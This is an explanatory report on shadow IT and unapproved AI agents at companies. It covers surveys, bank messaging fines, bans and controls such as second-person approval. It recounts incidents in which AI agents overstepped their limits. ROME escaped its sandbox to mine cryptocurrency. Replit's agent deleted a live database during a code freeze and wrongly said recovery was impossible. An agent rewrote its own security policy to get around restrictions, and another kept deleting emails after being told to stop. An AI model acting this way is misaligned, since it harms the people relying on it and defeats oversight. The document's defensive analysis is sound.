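The most common explanations for shadow IT in the studies are official software that doesn't do what people need and IT departments that don't understand other departments' work. Each appears in 41% of the studies, and slow IT departments appear in 21%. These percentages count the studies that mention a cause and don't measure how often it leads employees to shadow IT. Most of the studies used interviews and case studies, and only 16 of the 107 had a purely quantitative design. The review is therefore much better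 evidence of why employees turn to shadow IT than of how much good or harm it does.

Many employees who break IT rules don't know they are doing so. In one study in the review, 80% of those who had violated IT standards were unaware of it. In another, four of nine organisations had no policy covering shadow IT. An analyst who adds the Cline extension to a code editor may not think of it as installing software, so a clear rule about agents would probably prevent some unapproved use.

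A third of the studies mention higher productivity as a benefit, and a quarter mention innovation. At one company, employees had built a web platform that handled construction drawings, order schedules and price calculations for the sales staff and engineers. There is some evidence that people perform better with tools they have made themselves. They also rate those tools more highly, so a company shouldn't rely entirely on an employee's estimate of how much time a home-made agent saves.

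A third of the studies also report security and privacy risks. Others describe duplicated systems, inconsistent data and dependence on one person. If the analyst who wrote the invoice script leaves, colleagues may not know its rules for moving files, or even that it exists.

Managers' opinions of these risks depend on their jobs. In one set of interviews, all ten IT managers mentioned security threats from cloud services, but only four of ten business managers were concerned about security. A head of accounts who praises the invoice script and a head of IT who wants to remove it may both be describing it accurately.

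*Leaving the Shadow* examined 27 shadow systems through 35 interviews and found four outcomes after discovery: companies phased the system out, replaced it, transferred it to IT, or let the department keep running it openly. Transferring a system to IT can backfire. *Conceptualizing Shadow IT Integration Drawbacks from a Systemic Viewpoint* (2018) warns that integration can eliminate the benefits that made the system attractive. If IT took over the invoice script and then needed three weeks to add each new invoice format, the analyst would have a good reason to write another script.

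### Strict rules and bankers' phones

Many staff at US banks did business through private messaging apps even though the banks largely prohibited it. The banks are a hard test of prohibition because regulators have required securities firms to keep business records since the 1930s.

In December 2021, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined JPMorgan's securities business $125 million. According to the SEC's *JPMorgan Admits to Widespread Recordkeeping Failures* (2021), the firm admitted that from at least January 2018 to November 2020, employees had often discussed securities business by text, WhatsApp and personal email, and that it had preserved none of those messages. The practice was known inside the firm, and managing directors and other senior supervisors responsible for enforcing the policy against it also took part.

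Similar findings followed at other banks. The table gives some of the largest rounds, from the SEC (2022), Finance Magnates and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC, 2022), which regulates derivatives.

| Date | Regulator | Firms | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | SEC and CFTC | JPMorgan | $200 million |
| September 2022 | SEC | 16 | More than $1.1 billion |
| September 2022 | CFTC | 11 | More than $710 million |
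| August 2024 | SEC | 26 | $393 million |

The SEC (2026) counts 95 actions and $2.3 billion in penalties since its 2022 financial year. The CFTC's penalties since December 2021 had reached $1.237 billion, from 27 institutions, when it fined CIBC (FX News Group, *CFTC imposes $30M fine on Canadian Imperial Bank of Commerce*). Together, the two regulators' penalties total about $3.5 billion.

The SEC found that employees at all 16 firms in the 2022 round had broken the rules "at multiple levels of authority, including supervisors and senior executives". The CFTC (2024) made the same criticism of the investment bank Piper Sandler. According to the National Law Review, the 11 institutions that settled with the CFTC in 2022 acknowledged that they had known about the practice. Global Relay, which sells message archiving, reports in *CFTC fines two firms for firm-wide use of unapproved comms* that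 every employee whose personal device investigators sampled at US Bank and Oppenheimer had broken the policy. The samples may not have been random, so they don't show that everyone at those firms broke it.

The law firm Steptoe's *What's Next in SEC, CFTC Review of Recordkeeping on Personal Devices* explains part of the failure: most of the banks had prohibited the practice but hadn't adequately checked whether employees obeyed. The banks could archive what passed through their own systems, but employees also had phones that the banks didn't record. An accounts department could end up in a similar position if the company blocks agents on its laptops but staff have Claude or ChatGPT at home.

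It is hard to tell whether the fines changed employees' behaviour. Law360's *SEC Off-Channel Sweep Led To Recordkeeping Compliance* argues that the fines made firms put more effort into keeping records. That may have reduced private messaging, but measuring the change would require samples of employees' phones from before and after the fines.

Under its current leadership, the SEC no longer defends the campaign, saying that the cases identified no direct harm to investors and were a poor use of resources. In 2021 it said that JPMorgan's missing messages had deprived investigators of evidence, in some cases permanently. Both statements can be true, just as an unapproved agent could enter invoices correctly for a year and still leave the company unable to reconstruct the one payment that went wrong.

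The cases suggest that a company should find out early which agents its managers use. A head of accounts who runs supplier contracts through a personal agent is unlikely to report an analyst for doing the same.

### What the surveys of shadow AI measured

Most figures on unapproved AI come from companies that sell protection against it. The figures may still be accurate, but most support a weaker conclusion than the one in the headline.

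IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) was the first edition of its yearly study to cover shadow AI. IBM sells data security software and services, and the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, collects the data for the study. The report put the average cost of a breach at $4.44 million and found that shadow AI added $670,000 to the cost. Adebayo (2026), in *Shadow AI is already inside your company*, was still quoting the $670,000 figure in September 2026.

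The extra $670,000 is about 15% of the average cost, but a company that got rid of its shadow AI might not save that much. According to IBM's *2025 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2025), the higher cost is associated with a high level of shadow AI. Companies with a lot of it may also have weaker passwords, older software or slower security teams, all of which can make a breach more expensive. Of the organisations in the study, 63% either had no AI governance policy or were still writing one, according to Help Net Security's *Average global data breach cost now $4.44 million* (2025).

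The next edition covered 602 organisations in 16 countries that had suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reported that the share of security incidents involving shadow AI had more than doubled in a year, to 43%, and that those breaches had become more expensive. The average cost of a breach of any kind rose to $4.99 million, according to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026).

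Every organisation in IBM's sample had suffered a breach, so the study can't show whether shadow AI makes a breach more likely. Shadow AI can also be involved in an incident without having caused it. If twice as many employees used unapproved AI in 2026 as in 2025, about twice as many incidents would involve it even if the tools were harmless. The 43% figure is good evidence that unapproved AI has become common at breached companies, but weaker evidence that it is dangerous.

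Reco's *The State of Agent Security 2026* (2026) reports another widely quoted figure, 414 unapproved AI tools per 1,000 employees at small and mid-size firms. Reco took the figure from its own platform's records and gives the number of MCP servers it analysed, but not the number of companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *Four in Five AI Tools Run with No IT Oversight* (2026) says the records came from large enterprises, which is odd for a figure about smaller firms.

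The figure of 414 unapproved AI tools per 1,000 employees is more useful as a rough rate for small firms. At that rate, a company of twelve people would have about five, few enough for someone to review in an afternoon. The rate doesn't scale to large companies, because many employees use the same tools. A firm with 25 employees and ten unapproved tools has 400 per 1,000, but a company with 10,000 employees wouldn't have 4,000 different tools. Reco's records cover just over 260 AI agents and applications in total, so 414 is unlikely to be the number of different products at any one company.

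Reco's comparison between types of software is more informative. According to the SC Media (2026) summary, companies had authorised 79% of all their online software, while 80% of AI tools had no IT oversight. The same employees use both, which suggests that approval has fallen behind for AI in particular, rather than that employees ignore software rules in general. But Reco counts browser extensions and MCP servers as AI tools, and companies may never have had a process for approving those one by one.

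AvePoint, which sells data governance software, found that the share of organisations unable to tell whether employees used unapproved generative AI rose from 6.3% in 2025 to 17.6% in 2026, according to Enterprise DNA (2026). These organisations may have lost track of what employees use, or they may have become more realistic about how much they ever knew. Cisco's experience with cloud services makes the second explanation at least plausible.

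### Bans and approved alternatives

Companies began restricting ChatGPT within months of its release. JPMorgan limited employees' use of it in February 2023. That May, Bloomberg reported that Samsung had banned generative AI tools on company devices after employees uploaded sensitive source code to ChatGPT. The restrictions gave both companies time to arrange approved tools. Samsung was preparing its own, and in 2024 JPMorgan gave tens of thousands of employees an approved assistant.

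OpenClaw got a similar reception. In February 2026, WIRED reported that a Meta executive had told a team to keep it off their work laptops or risk losing their jobs. Valere, a smaller software company, also banned it, then let its researchers test it on an old computer. That is probably better than a permanent ban, because the company learns what the agent can do before employees ask for it again.

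In the spring of 2023, Italy's data protection authority caused ChatGPT to become unavailable there. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 software developers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Over the same period, Italians' use of tools to bypass internet blocks rose significantly.

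That was a national ban, and an employer has powers that a government doesn't, such as blocking ChatGPT on company laptops and disciplining staff who ignore the rule. But the Italian result resembles what happened at the banks, because the ban disrupted work at first and some people then moved to channels that were harder to see.

Klotz and colleagues consider a complete ban on shadow IT unreasonable because shadow IT has benefits, and they prefer to allow it under supervision. They think a strict ban may make sense for critical processes and heavily regulated businesses. But such a ban depends on enforcement, since the banks that received the messaging fines were heavily regulated and had banned the practice. In an opinion piece, *Cracking down on shadow AI is making your business less secure*, Goyal (2026) argues that bans increase the risk. That could happen if employees moved their work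 from monitored laptops to private ones, but a company would have to measure how many did so to know whether it had.

There is also some evidence that approved alternatives may not replace shadow systems. One study in the review found that people who used shadow systems thought the official system was just as useful as everyone else did. The researchers concluded that improving the official system would probably not stop people from using others. An approved AI agent could therefore be popular while employees continue to use unapproved ones.

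No published study appears to have measured unapproved agent use at a company before and after it introduced an approved agent. A company could make a simple version of this comparison itself. Suppose it gives the accounts department an approved agent in March and makes the equally large sales department wait until June. In February, 40 people in each department connect to unapproved AI services. In May, 22 people in accounts and 35 in sales do.

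Unapproved use fell by 18 people in accounts but also by five in sales, which had no approved agent. The approved agent therefore probably accounts for about 13 of the 18. The company should also ask employees, without threatening to punish them, whether they have moved work to their phones or home computers, because that would lower the network count without reducing unapproved use.

Until someone publishes such results, the best-supported policy is to offer an approved agent that does what employees want and to ban only the few uses that could do serious damage. For example, a company could offer everyone an agent that drafts replies to suppliers, but forbid agents that can change bank details unless they are supervised. It would then have far fewer violations to deal with than if it banned every agent.

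### How agents differ from earlier shadow IT

Most of the cloud services in Cisco's count could lose or expose the data that employees put in them. An agent can do that too, but Ward (2026), in *How can IT leaders tackle shadow agentic AI threats*, points out that unapproved agents can also query databases and modify production records without supervision. A company that took six months to discover an unapproved file-sharing service often still had time to move the files somewhere safer, but an agent with access to the payments spreadsheet could send £40,000 to the wrong account on its first day.

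The number of agents is therefore a poor measure of the risk. Ten agents that summarise meetings may pose less risk than one that can edit supplier records, so an administrator who finds agents in use should first check what each one can change.

Unlike a spreadsheet, an agent can also add tools to itself. A coding agent may download a library, write a script or connect to a new MCP server to finish a job. In Reco's analysis of 500 published MCP servers, half could run commands on the computer, and 62% could both read local files and reach the internet. Reco also reports that 12% of the add-ons in OpenClaw's marketplace were malicious. These figures describe what was available to download, not what employees had installed. But they mean that an agent's approval in January is little evidence of what it can do in June, and that even an honest employee may not be able to list its tools.

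The limits on who can build software have also weakened. Klotz and colleagues list easier technology among the things that made shadow IT possible, and agents have made it easier still. *AI Tools Are Provided Full Enterprise Access* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that the company Ospin analyzed business systems in 2026 and found an average of one agent per employee, including unfinished drafts. Employees without an engineering background were building 67% of the agents. People who weren't programmers also built most spreadsheets, but a spreadsheet error usually had no effect until somebody read the wrong total, while an agent may act on the total before anyone reads it.

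Finally, agents can arrive inside software that the company has already approved. In Adebayo's example, a marketing manager switches on an AI feature. The manager hasn't broken a rule against unapproved software, and someone checking the list of approved programs would find nothing wrong. A rule about actions, such as requiring a second person to approve changes to bank details, would still apply, whether the agent came from a website, a colleague's script or an update to the accounting program.

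## What do real incidents show about these controls?

In the best-documented incidents, ordinary security monitoring detected an agent that acted conspicuously, but nothing stopped agents from doing damage that their permissions allowed. In the incident that affected the most devices, attackers used a company's own device management software to erase them, and no AI agent was involved.

### Alibaba's firewall and the ROME agent

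A team linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba developed ROME, a language model for agents, and described it in the technical report *Let It Flow* (2025). The team trained ROME partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds. During these attempts, ROME could call tools and run code inside a sandbox that was supposed to contain it.

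Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the servers training a model called ROME. They included attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a faulty network setting or an outside attacker. But the violations recurred at irregular times over several training runs, so the team compared the alert times with its training records. The alerts consistently coincided with episodes in which ROME was using tools, and the model's logs showed that ROME had started those steps itself.

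ROME, an AI agent, opened an unauthorised remote-access connection to an outside address and used processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. It had not been prompted to do either. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that researchers then tightened the model's restrictions.

The firewall detected the mining without a rule about AI agents, because mining traffic breaks the same rule whether a criminal or an agent causes it. But nothing in the alerts indicated that an agent was responsible. The team worked that out only because it had kept detailed logs of what ROME did, and a company would have no such logs for an analyst's home-made script.

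The Alibaba incident also happened during training, not office work, and unusual traffic is probably easier to spot on a training server than on a developer's laptop. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which tests a detector for unapproved agents, points out that developers and their ordinary tools spend all day doing much of what agents do, such as editing files, installing packages, starting command shells and opening encrypted connections. An alert like the one that got a whole team out of bed at Alibaba might be one of hundreds from a software company's laptops.

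### Replit's deleted database

Replit runs an online service where people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded the software business community SaaStr, was using it to build an app. After nine days, the agent deleted the app's live database, which SaaStr says held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing, and had repeated the instruction in eleven all-caps warnings. But the freeze existed only as text in the agent's prompt, and SaaStr says Replit offered no way to enforce one. The agent could also write to the live data because the test and published versions of the app shared a database, which Lemkin hadn't realised. When some of its queries returned nothing, the agent ran commands that destroyed the records.

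The agent told Lemkin that recovery was impossible. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data anyway. SaaStr describes the agent's answer as deception, but also says that the agent couldn't read Replit's documentation on backups, so it may have been wrong. Either way, a user who believed the agent might have given up on months of work. After an incident, a company should check the backup system itself rather than rely on the agent's answer.

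Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, didn't dispute the cause and called the deletion "unacceptable". Replit separated test databases from live ones, improved its restore function and began work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Replit now says that for most apps the agent can look at live data only through a read-only copy. A command to delete records in that copy fails whatever the model decides, a guarantee that warnings can't provide. But the agent still writes the app's code, and the published app can change live data, so a faulty instruction in that code could delete live records after somebody publishes it.

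Neither device management nor DLP would have helped, because the agent ran on Replit's servers and no data left.

### Amazon and "user error"

In December 2025, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had an interruption to Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending. According to press reports collected by the AI Incident Database, it lasted 13 hours. The Financial Times, citing Amazon employees, blamed Amazon's coding agent, Kiro. Kiro had reportedly decided to "delete and re-create the environment" it was working on, according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*.

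Amazon rejects this account. It says that the cause was a role, or set of permissions, that someone had misconfigured, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. Only one service in one of its 39 regions failed, and no customers contacted Amazon about it. A senior AWS employee quoted by The Decoder said that engineers had let the agent fix a problem without intervening, and that the result was "entirely foreseeable".

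Both explanations can be true. The role gave Kiro the ability to delete the environment, and Kiro's model led it to do so. An engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment too, but might have tried a smaller repair first. Amazon also said that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, according to *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, a copy of the Financial Times article. Testing this would require knowing how many changes engineers make with and without agents and how many of each go wrong, but Amazon's statement doesn't give those figures.

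It is also unclear whether anyone approved the deletion. Amazon told CRN that Kiro requests authorisation before it acts. An engineer may have granted the request without thinking through the consequences, or may have configured Kiro to act without authorisation. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which would be a sensible precaution either way.

The two sides also disagree about a second incident. Employees told the Financial Times that it involved another Amazon coding tool, Q Developer. Amazon first replied that "both instances" were user error and that the second hadn't affected a customer-facing AWS service. It later called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". These replies are consistent if the second incident affected only internal systems, but outsiders can't check whether it did.

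### Bad advice at Meta

In March 2026, an AI agent at Meta caused a data exposure without accessing the data itself. AI Incident Database's *Meta internal AI agent* summarises reports that the agent posted inaccurate technical advice on an internal forum without anyone's approval. An employee followed the advice, which made sensitive company and user data accessible to employees who weren't authorised to see it. Meta confirmed the incident to the press. Knowles (2026) reports in *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak* that the incident set off a "Sev-1" alert and lasted about two hours.

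Meta put part of the responsibility on the engineer, who could have checked the advice first, and said that a human colleague might have given equally bad advice. That is true, but an engineer can usually judge how reliable a colleague's advice is from clues such as whether the colleague has worked on that system, while an agent's wrong answers may read exactly like its right ones.

Most of the controls in the previous sections would have helped little in this incident. The agent only posted text, and there was no reason for a prompt injection scan to block it. Restricting the agent's access to data wouldn't have helped, because the employee made the harmful change with their own permissions. In the system's log, that change would look like any other change by an engineer, and an investigator would need the forum post to connect it to an agent. The most relevant control is requiring a person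 to approve the text before the agent posts it, and according to the reports, the agent posted without that approval.

### How the four tasks went

None of these incidents shows whether a company can find an agent it doesn't know about, because all four organisations knew they were using one. The table covers the other three tasks.

| Incident | What raised the alarm | Limit | Stop | Reconstruct |
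|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Alibaba Cloud's firewall | Failed: the agent acted outside its sandbox | Failed at first: violations recurred over several runs | Worked: the team matched alerts with the agent's logs |
| Replit | The user | Failed: the agent could write to the live database | Failed: the freeze was only an instruction | Partly: the deletion was clear, but the agent was wrong about recovery |
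| Kiro | Not public | Failed: the role allowed too much | Failed | Partly: Amazon identified the role, but the agent's part is in dispute |
| Meta | An internal alert | Failed: the agent posted without approval | Late: about two hours | Worked: Meta traced the exposure to the advice |

Stopping an agent is hard partly because agents are fast. In September 2026, a developer alleged that Claude Code had deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. At that rate, an agent would delete more than 4,600 files in the ten seconds a person might need to notice and press a stop button, and a device policy that took 15 minutes to arrive would be too late. A stop command also may not work immediately. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who leads alignment work at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, described an OpenClaw agent that kept trying to delete hundreds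 of emails after repeated commands to stop.

When a company fails to stop an agent, it depends on its backups. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent in October 2026 that had access to a production server and reportedly erased a finished season of television. The backup also failed. Lemkin's database was in much the same danger, and the outcomes differed mainly because a working copy of the database existed.

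### An attack through device management

On 11 March 2026, attackers erased many devices at Stryker, an American medical technology company. Fixed Intel, reproducing a report by the security news site BleepingComputer, puts the number at nearly 80,000. A source told BleepingComputer that the attackers had taken over an administrator's account, created a new account with the highest level of authority, and used Intune's ordinary wipe command.

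Handala, the group that claimed the attack, said it had wiped far more systems, over 200,000, and had forced Stryker to close offices in 79 countries (McCann, 2026, *Stryker Cyberattackers Used Microsoft Intune to Wipe Thousands of Devices*). Attackers have a reason to exaggerate. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that public reporting links Handala to Iran's intelligence ministry.

The attack matters for agent oversight because administrators use the same console to distribute the limits on agents. Anyone who controls the console can remove a container policy or switch off runtime protection on every managed device, which attracts less attention than erasing the devices.

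A wipe command is not suspicious by itself. The security company Guardz examined 184 wipe and removal commands that its small-business customers had sent through Intune, 120 of them full wipes. It reports in *The Stryker Story* that all 184 were legitimate, for reasons such as lost laptops and departing staff. An alert for every wipe would therefore produce mostly false alarms. The number of wipes in a short time is a better signal. If a company normally wipes three laptops a week, its security team should get an alert when ten are wiped in an hour, and preferably the console should block any more.

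A week after the attack, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA (2026), urged organisations to do three things:

- give each administrator only the permissions that the job requires, including which devices they can act on
- require sign-in methods that resist phishing
- require a second administrator account to approve wipes, scripts, changes to roles and other high-impact actions.

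CISA wrote the advice with Intune in mind, but says that the principles apply to other device management software, which would include Jamf.

### The agent that rewrote the policy

CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, said at the RSAC security conference in March 2026 that a company gave an AI agent its security policy and the agent rewrote the policy to get around the restrictions, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI agents are about to overtake cybersecurity* (2026). *AI Agent Breaches Fortune 50 Security*, an online retelling, adds that the agent belonged to the company's chief executive and had valid credentials. The agent had found a problem it lacked permission to fix, so it removed the restriction.

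The published accounts omit the company's name, what harm followed and how anyone noticed. Conference Intel's *The Crash Test is Over*, an AI-written review of the talk, describes such anecdotes as stories customers had told Kurtz. CrowdStrike also had a commercial interest in the story, because it launched products for monitoring agents at the same conference (CrowdStrike, 2026). The story is therefore weak evidence that agents do this often, or even that events happened quite as Kurtz described them.

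Whether or not the story is accurate, the failure it describes can happen wherever an agent has delegated access from someone who can edit the agent's restrictions. A chief executive's account may well have more authority than the job requires, because few people in IT want to refuse a chief executive's request for access. A company can prevent this failure by ensuring that an agent's account can't change the agent's own restrictions.

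### AI agents that administer devices

That precaution is harder to apply when the agent's job is to change restrictions. Microsoft has added several AI agents to Intune, and the question from Kurtz's story applies to them too. The table's sources are Petri's *Ignite 2025*, Devicebase's *Security Copilot in Intune agents are available for public preview* (2025) and Microsoft's announcement of 17 November 2026.

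| Agent in Intune | What it does |
|---|---|
| Policy Configuration Agent | Turns written requirements into device policies |
| Change Review Agent | Assesses scripts that are waiting for a second administrator's approval, and recommends a decision |
| An agent for removing devices | Identifies devices that the company should remove from management |
| Vulnerability Remediation Agent (limited public preview) | Plans and carries out updates to apps and operating systems |

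The first three mainly prepare decisions for an administrator to make. The Vulnerability Remediation Agent can also carry out its plan on managed devices, so a mistake could affect many laptops before anyone had checked one.

The Policy Configuration Agent originally ran under an administrator's identity. By May 2026, Microsoft was planning a public preview that would give the agent its own identity. This should make its changes easier to pick out in the logs, but it doesn't necessarily reduce what the agent can do, because the agent still works on behalf of the signed-in administrator, within that person's permissions.

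Suppose the developer of the payment program complains that Codex can't download a code library. An administrator asks an AI agent to fix the problem, and the agent writes a policy that allows external connections in Codex's containers on all 400 developers' laptops. The policy fixes the problem, and the administrator is entitled to approve it, but it also removes the restriction that would have kept stolen passwords from leaving those laptops. Nobody attacked the agent, and the change would be logged as authorised.

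### What a second person and tamper protection can do

Intune offers second-person approval through Multi Admin Approval, which holds one administrator's change until another administrator account approves it. In the example, the second administrator might ask why 400 laptops need a new network policy when only one developer complained.

Requiring approval from a second account protects against an attacker only if the attacker can't control both accounts. CISA's alert refers to "a second administrative account", and one person or program could hold two. Changes to administrators' roles therefore need approval as well. Microsoft recommends requiring approval for role changes, wipes and scripts in guidance quoted by TechTarget's *CISA urges companies to bolster Microsoft Intune systems after Stryker cyberattack*. For the same reason, no AI agent should have an account that can approve changes.

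The approver also has to understand the request. The Change Review Agent could help, since a script may be hundreds of lines long and the approver may be busy. But if approvers accept its recommendation every time, an AI agent is effectively making the decision. A script could also contain a prompt injection meant to influence the agent's review. An approver should at least write down what the script will change before looking at the recommendation.

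The number of approval requests will probably grow. In November 2025, Microsoft said that requests from agents would appear in the same list as those from people. Administrators could allow routine updates to a few test laptops without approval, so that the second person has time to read requests for changes that affect many devices or loosen a restriction before approving them.

Requiring a second administrator to approve wipes also causes delays in emergencies. If someone steals a laptop at midnight, the wipe has to wait for that approval, so the company needs two administrators on call or a narrow exception for wiping a single device.

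Tamper protection prevents users and programs on a device from switching off its security software. If the antivirus blocked an installation and Claude Code on the analyst's laptop tried to disable the antivirus, tamper protection should prevent it. Microsoft's plans in May included a preview of a stronger version called Controlled Configuration, which locks Defender's antivirus settings to the values the administrator chose and overrides Group Policy, local changes and scripts.

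Controlled Configuration takes the correct settings from Intune and Defender's own management service. If an attacker or a mistaken agent changes a setting there, every laptop will enforce the wrong value and resist attempts to correct it locally. A company therefore needs both tamper protection on its devices and a second person's approval for changes made in its console. Tamper protection for antivirus also doesn't protect an agent's other limits, such as those in a settings file that only the agent's own program checks.

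### Incidents that nobody noticed

The public record includes only harm that somebody noticed and made public. Most of the incidents above were hard to miss because a firewall raised severe alerts, a database was empty, a service stopped or thousands of devices went blank. Less obvious harm can last much longer. Copilot summarised labelled emails for at least 13 days before Microsoft's advisory, and thieves spent ten days copying data with tokens from Salesloft Drift.

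Suppose agents delete something important 100 times in a year and enter a wrong bank account number 100 times. Companies notice 90 of the deletions but only 10 of the wrong numbers. If they publish the same share of the errors they notice of each kind, deletions will appear nine times as common as wrong numbers.

Some incidents are also more likely to be made public than others. Lemkin posted about the deletion while it was still unfolding, but the Kiro story came from anonymous employees, and Kurtz's customers remain unnamed. Incidents involving unapproved agents are probably the most under-reported, since employees who aren't supposed to have an agent have good reason to keep quiet about its mistakes. *Detecting Shadow AI* adds that a working agent can be a few dozen lines of code that run for a few seconds, so software that checks a device only periodically may never record it.

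The record also leaves out cases where controls worked, such as when a container denies an agent access to a password folder. It can therefore show some of the ways these controls fail, but not how often. Larger collections have the same problem. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents did damage without an attacker, but that count can't be turned into a rate without knowing whether it came from 10,000 agents or 50 million. Cyera also has a commercial interest in the finding because it sells protection for AI systems.

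A company can get better evidence about its own agents by checking a random sample of their work, including work that nobody has complained about. If someone compares 300 randomly chosen changes by the invoice agent with the original invoices and finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1%, since a 1% rate would produce at least one error in the sample about 95% of the time. An agent that makes 5,000 changes a month could still make almost 50 errors, so every change to bank details needs a check.

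## Should a company supervise an agent as it supervises an employee?

A company can supervise an agent partly as it supervises an employee, with separate accounts, narrow permissions and logs. But some safeguards against staff depend on people fearing punishment, working slowly and making different mistakes from one another, and little of that is true of agents. A permitted action can also be a mistake, so somebody or something has to check the work itself.

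### The case for treating agents as insiders

In security, an insider is someone with legitimate access to a company's systems, such as an employee or contractor. Insiders can do harm on purpose or by accident, and an outsider can do harm by taking over an insider's account. Companies therefore give each person an account, limit what it can access and log its activity.

Microsoft wants its customers to treat agents the same way. On 19 October 2026 Hayete Gallot, who runs Microsoft Security, published a blog post called *Securing the agentic insider*. As Cornelißen summarises it, companies that put agents to work internally implicitly trust them, although the agents often have too many permissions. Gallot wrote that "frontier models, regardless of their origin, cannot be trusted", meaning the most capable models from any maker. Her reason is that training rewards models for reaching goals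 and that they don't know a company's rules, not that they are malicious. According to *Microsoft targets the 'agentic insider' with new controls for rogue AI agents* (Riley, 2026), some models will reach a goal in ways nobody intended, including by colluding with other agents.

Nine days earlier, Microsoft's chief executive had made a longer argument in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (Nadella, 2026). He points out that engineers could trace the behaviour of older software to a particular piece of code, but can't do this with a language model. Any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or fall under someone else's control, so a company should plan for both.

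Nadella's main recommendation is to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". The controls on a model should be outside it, where it can't change them. An authorised person should be able to pause the model in the middle of a task, and the company should be able to reconstruct what happened without relying on the model's account. Nadella also wants models to show their reasoning in readable text, but doesn't consider this text dependable, because nobody yet knows how to make it consistently faithful. A second model can check the first, but the company may then be unable to explain either model.

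The comparison with employees is most helpful when deciding how much authority to give an agent. A company can employ a brilliant analyst without letting them sign payments from its treasury account. *Treat your AI models as insider risk* (Neely, 2026) uses this example to separate what someone is able to do from what they are allowed to do. Companies usually have different people decide these two things, but one employee often decides both for an agent with a single click.

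*AI Agent Security Risks*, by the security company Huntress, describes OpenClaw agents connected to organisations' Microsoft accounts with permission to read and change the whole company directory, alter how people sign in, and grant permissions on other users' behalf. In many cases one employee had connected the agent to a mailbox or calendar, and nobody had reviewed what else it could do. The report comes from a vendor, but the remedy is an ordinary permission review, which would be just as useful for a person's account.

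According to Riley, Microsoft's planned controls would also prevent an agent from ever holding more authority than the person it works for. That limit would have helped with the insider who had a software-updating agent delete firewall logs, because the insider had no right to delete them and so the agent wouldn't have either.

Microsoft also sells many of the controls it recommends, including the Guardian Agents meant to check other agents. Neely (2026), in *Microsoft warns customers not to trust the AI it sells*, discounts the warning for that reason but still gives it some weight, because companies rarely criticize systems they have invested billions in. This is weak reassurance, because a customer who believes the warning may keep the models and also buy the controls.

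### The case against: boundaries and actions

Tallam accepts narrow permissions and separate identities but argues that existing security systems can't judge what an agent is doing with them. The table lists the five shortcomings and the proposed remedies.

| What existing systems do | What Tallam would add |
|---|---|
| Judge one request at a time | Judge the agent's plan before it acts |
| Check one account, usually the latest to make a request | Check the whole chain, from the clerk to the last helper agent |
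| State permissions in absolute terms | Give each agent less authority than whoever delegated the job to it |
| Decide each request without reference to earlier ones | Take account of what the agent has already read and done |
| Answer only yes or no | Also pause, ask a person, narrow the permissions, change the request, postpone it or undo its effect |

A single component would make each decision, and the company's existing controls would enforce it. If one of those controls couldn't enforce its part of the decision, the action wouldn't go ahead.

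The rule about chains is simple to calculate: an agent may do only what everyone in its chain may do. Suppose a clerk can read invoices, make payments and email suppliers. The clerk lets the invoice agent read invoices and make payments, and the invoice agent starts a helper with tools for reading invoices and sending email. The helper's authority is

{read, pay, email} ∩ {read, pay} ∩ {read, email} = {read}

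so it can't email anyone. A system that looked only at the helper's own permissions would let it send the message.

Tallam also wants approval rules to cover effects instead of named actions. If a rule requires approval for the "make payment" command, an agent might add the invoice to tomorrow's payment batch without triggering it. A rule that covers anything that moves money would apply to both actions.

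Tallam built the core of the decision system and tested it without live agents. The software calculated the chains of authority correctly in every trial, kept records from which events could be reconstructed, and detected tampering as designed. Each decision took under ten microseconds, less than a ten-thousandth of the time Tallam expects even a fast agent action to take. The tests show that the software applies its rules correctly and quickly, but not that a company could write suitable rules or that an agent would follow the plan it submits. Tallam argues for the design's main safety properties but hasn't formally proved them.

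There is better evidence for a related system, CaMeL, which works out an agent's steps from the user's request alone, so that text in a document can't change them. According to Tallam, it completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test of office-style work, compared with 84% without the protection. This loss is modest, but CaMeL defends against prompt injection, which is only one way an agent can go wrong.

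The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Nadella and Tallam both rely on security principles from the 1970s, and both want the controls outside the model. Tallam objects that today's tools lack the information to apply those principles to a long series of actions.

### The same invoice, paid twice

Suppose Harlow Paper delivers £8,400 of paper to a company and emails invoice 4471 on Monday. The company's invoice agent has its own account, which may pay approved suppliers up to £10,000 at a time. The agent checks the amount against the order and pays. On Thursday Harlow sends a payment reminder with the same invoice attached as a scan under a different file name. The amount still matches the order, so the agent pays again.

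Nobody attacked the agent, the invoice is genuine, and the money goes to the right account. Microsoft has warned that a system can be "working as designed" and still take steps that a person would be unlikely to approve. The table shows how each control would probably handle the second payment, based on how the controls work rather than on a test.

| Control | Would it notice? | What it would need to know |
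|---|---|---|
| Permissions and a separate agent identity | No; the agent may pay Harlow | That the company no longer owes the money |
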